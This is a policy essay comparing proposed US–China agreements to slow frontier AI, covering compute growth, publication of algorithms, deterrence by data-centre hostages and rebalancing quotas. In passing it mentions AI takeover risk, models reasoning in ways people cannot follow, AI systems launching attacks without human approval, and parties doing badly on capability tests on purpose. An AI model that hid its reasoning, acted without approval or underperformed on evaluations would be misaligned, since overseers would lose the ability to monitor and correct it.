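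With publication, the United States would give up most of the benefit of its lead in algorithms while also accepting a smaller advantage in compute. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, worries that if the deal then fails, China's industrial strength might let it win the race, because it would have the latest algorithms and far more compute relative to the United States than it has today. He would prefer a version of Plan A that preserves more of the present balance, although he thinks the plan's reduction in the risk of an AI takeover outweighs this drawback.

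### Who decides, and who agrees to be equal

The critic 1a3orn welcomes Plan A's openness about how companies train AI, but argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan contains only half of a deal. The plan explains at length how governments would make all use of compute visible, but it lacks procedures for making decisions. Suppose a new training method works much better on American chips than on Chinese ones, and the United States wants to permit it while China calls it too dangerous. After inspectors establish what the method does, the Consortium would still have to decide whether to allow it.

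A default rule would let a deal survive disagreements for a while. If the ceiling stays where it is until both governments agree to raise it, a disagreement delays progress without ending the deal. MIRI's draft treats disputes over its limits in much the same way. But Alexander expects a deal that goes unchanged for too long to fall apart, and a long stalemate would suit whichever state benefited more from the existing ceiling. Disputes about cheating would be harder to handle, because doing nothing about a violation favours the violator.

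Friedman objects that Plan A attributes China's reluctance to a lack of information. In the scenario, Chinese leaders want a deal once they understand the stakes. Friedman thinks they might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to a more capable international system that exposes their research, constrains their military and weakens the Communist Party. If so, a larger share of compute would not be enough to persuade them.

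Plan A offers China a great deal, including two and a half times its previous share of world compute. Alexander adds that the scenario is meant to show foreign governments behaving believably. However, it assumes that the United States makes only good choices.

The scenario assumes American consent, which may be the harder half of the bargain to secure. Plan A would leave the United States with 1.75 times China's compute, so it doesn't ask for a quota that would reverse the leader's advantage, which no leader accepted in the naval treaties or SALT I. But it does ask for much larger concessions than delaying three cruisers.

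### Compute that builds up during a slowdown

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A restrains software while compute keeps growing. World compute increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway acceleration in AI research five times as fast. If the deal broke down, the acceleration would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An acceleration that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

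Getting five times the speed from ten times the compute corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 in the growth models. If λ were 0.5, the speedup would be 10-fold in 2033 and 100-fold in 2040, so the year would shrink to about five weeks and then to less than four days.

Publishing the algorithms keeps the two states level during the agreement, but it also makes the problem worse. Either state could break the deal and immediately start using every method that the Consortium had judged too dangerous.

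At such speeds, starting first matters far more than having 10% more compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that a state that resumed unrestricted research one day before its rival in 2033 would gain as much as from a 25-day head start before the deal. In 2040, one day would equal a head start of about 20 months. A sunset clause would give both states a known date to prepare for, and starting even a day late would put either at a serious disadvantage. If a treaty lets compute accumulate, a later expiry date is therefore more dangerous.

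How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if AI were almost certain to cause human extinction anyway, faster acceleration could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented runaway acceleration, the build-up would remove that protection.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each deter cheating by threatening to destroy the other's data centres. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working. China's data centres would be in Canada, under similar American control. Also to deter cheating, each country's chip factories and robots would be in the zones for economic growth, where the other could easily destroy them.

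Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China responded, both would lose their data centres and be left with the chips in cold storage, where the American advantage is still 10 to 1. Responding would therefore leave China relatively weaker, so it might instead join the race with its existing 1.75-to-1 disadvantage. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the attack without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but a false alarm catastrophic.

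Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. This resembles the fixed quotas of the 110-to-100 example and leaves much less unused compute for a race after the deal ends. It would also be easier to reverse, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. He leans towards starting this way but isn't sure it is safer. With more compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, while efficient smaller models may reason in internal numbers that people can't follow.

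A freeze on hardware, though, would still let the stronger state pull ahead through software it doesn't share, which Plan A's publication rule was supposed to prevent. Davidson worries that better software would leak to secret projects, so he proposes stronger security and a preference for algorithms that work only with a lot of compute. Both measures could widen the gap between the two states, because stronger security slows copying and compute-heavy algorithms favour the state with larger clusters.

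### Pacing proposals and the US–China dialogue

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps for approaching more powerful AI more slowly. The news agency ANI listed them as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

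Evaluators inside American companies would not limit China's progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The coordinated steps therefore matter most for the balance between the countries, and they are the steps no company can take alone.

Other American proposals would widen the gap before any negotiation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in talks. It also calls for verification technology that would make an agreement possible between governments that distrust each other. The think tank IFP wants industry and CAISI, the US testing centre, to lead a consortium to develop this technology.

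A longer US lead might make China more willing to sign, because the alternative to a deal would look worse. But the gap on the first day of the agreement would also be larger, so the United States would have to give up more to reach anything like Plan A's terms.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits compute. They resemble the opening stages of Scher and colleagues' six-stage path to their treaty, in which governments first exchange information and set up secure communications.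 Limits on training come only in the third stage.

### Which of the three responses the plans use

The table compares the plans with the three responses that negotiators might use against a growing gap.

| Plan | Short term | Expiry date | Rebalancing | Main protection against a growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | No, unlimited duration | No | No, although common limits can change | Ban on research into better algorithms and chips |
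| Plan A, as Alexander and Forethought describe it | No, but it aims to finish by about 2040 | None described | Partly, because China's share of compute rises | Published research and a common ceiling |
| Davidson's alternative | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed | Fixed hardware and slow software progress |
| Amodei's pacing steps | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed | Coordination on the pace of progress |

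None of the plans has a short term or a sunset clause, and none adjusts quotas when measurements show that one state has moved ahead. The main reason is that the plans treat the end of an agreement as a greater danger than inequality between the states in it. The restrictions are meant to last until AI is safe, and an expiry date could restart the race before then.

MIRI's draft already contains part of what a rebalancing rule would need. Its technical body could test the models that states train within the limits, to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Under the draft, the body would use the results only to change limits that apply equally to everyone. Negotiators could use the same tests to compare the two states' algorithms and adjust their quotas, but each state would then have a reason to do badly on purpose.
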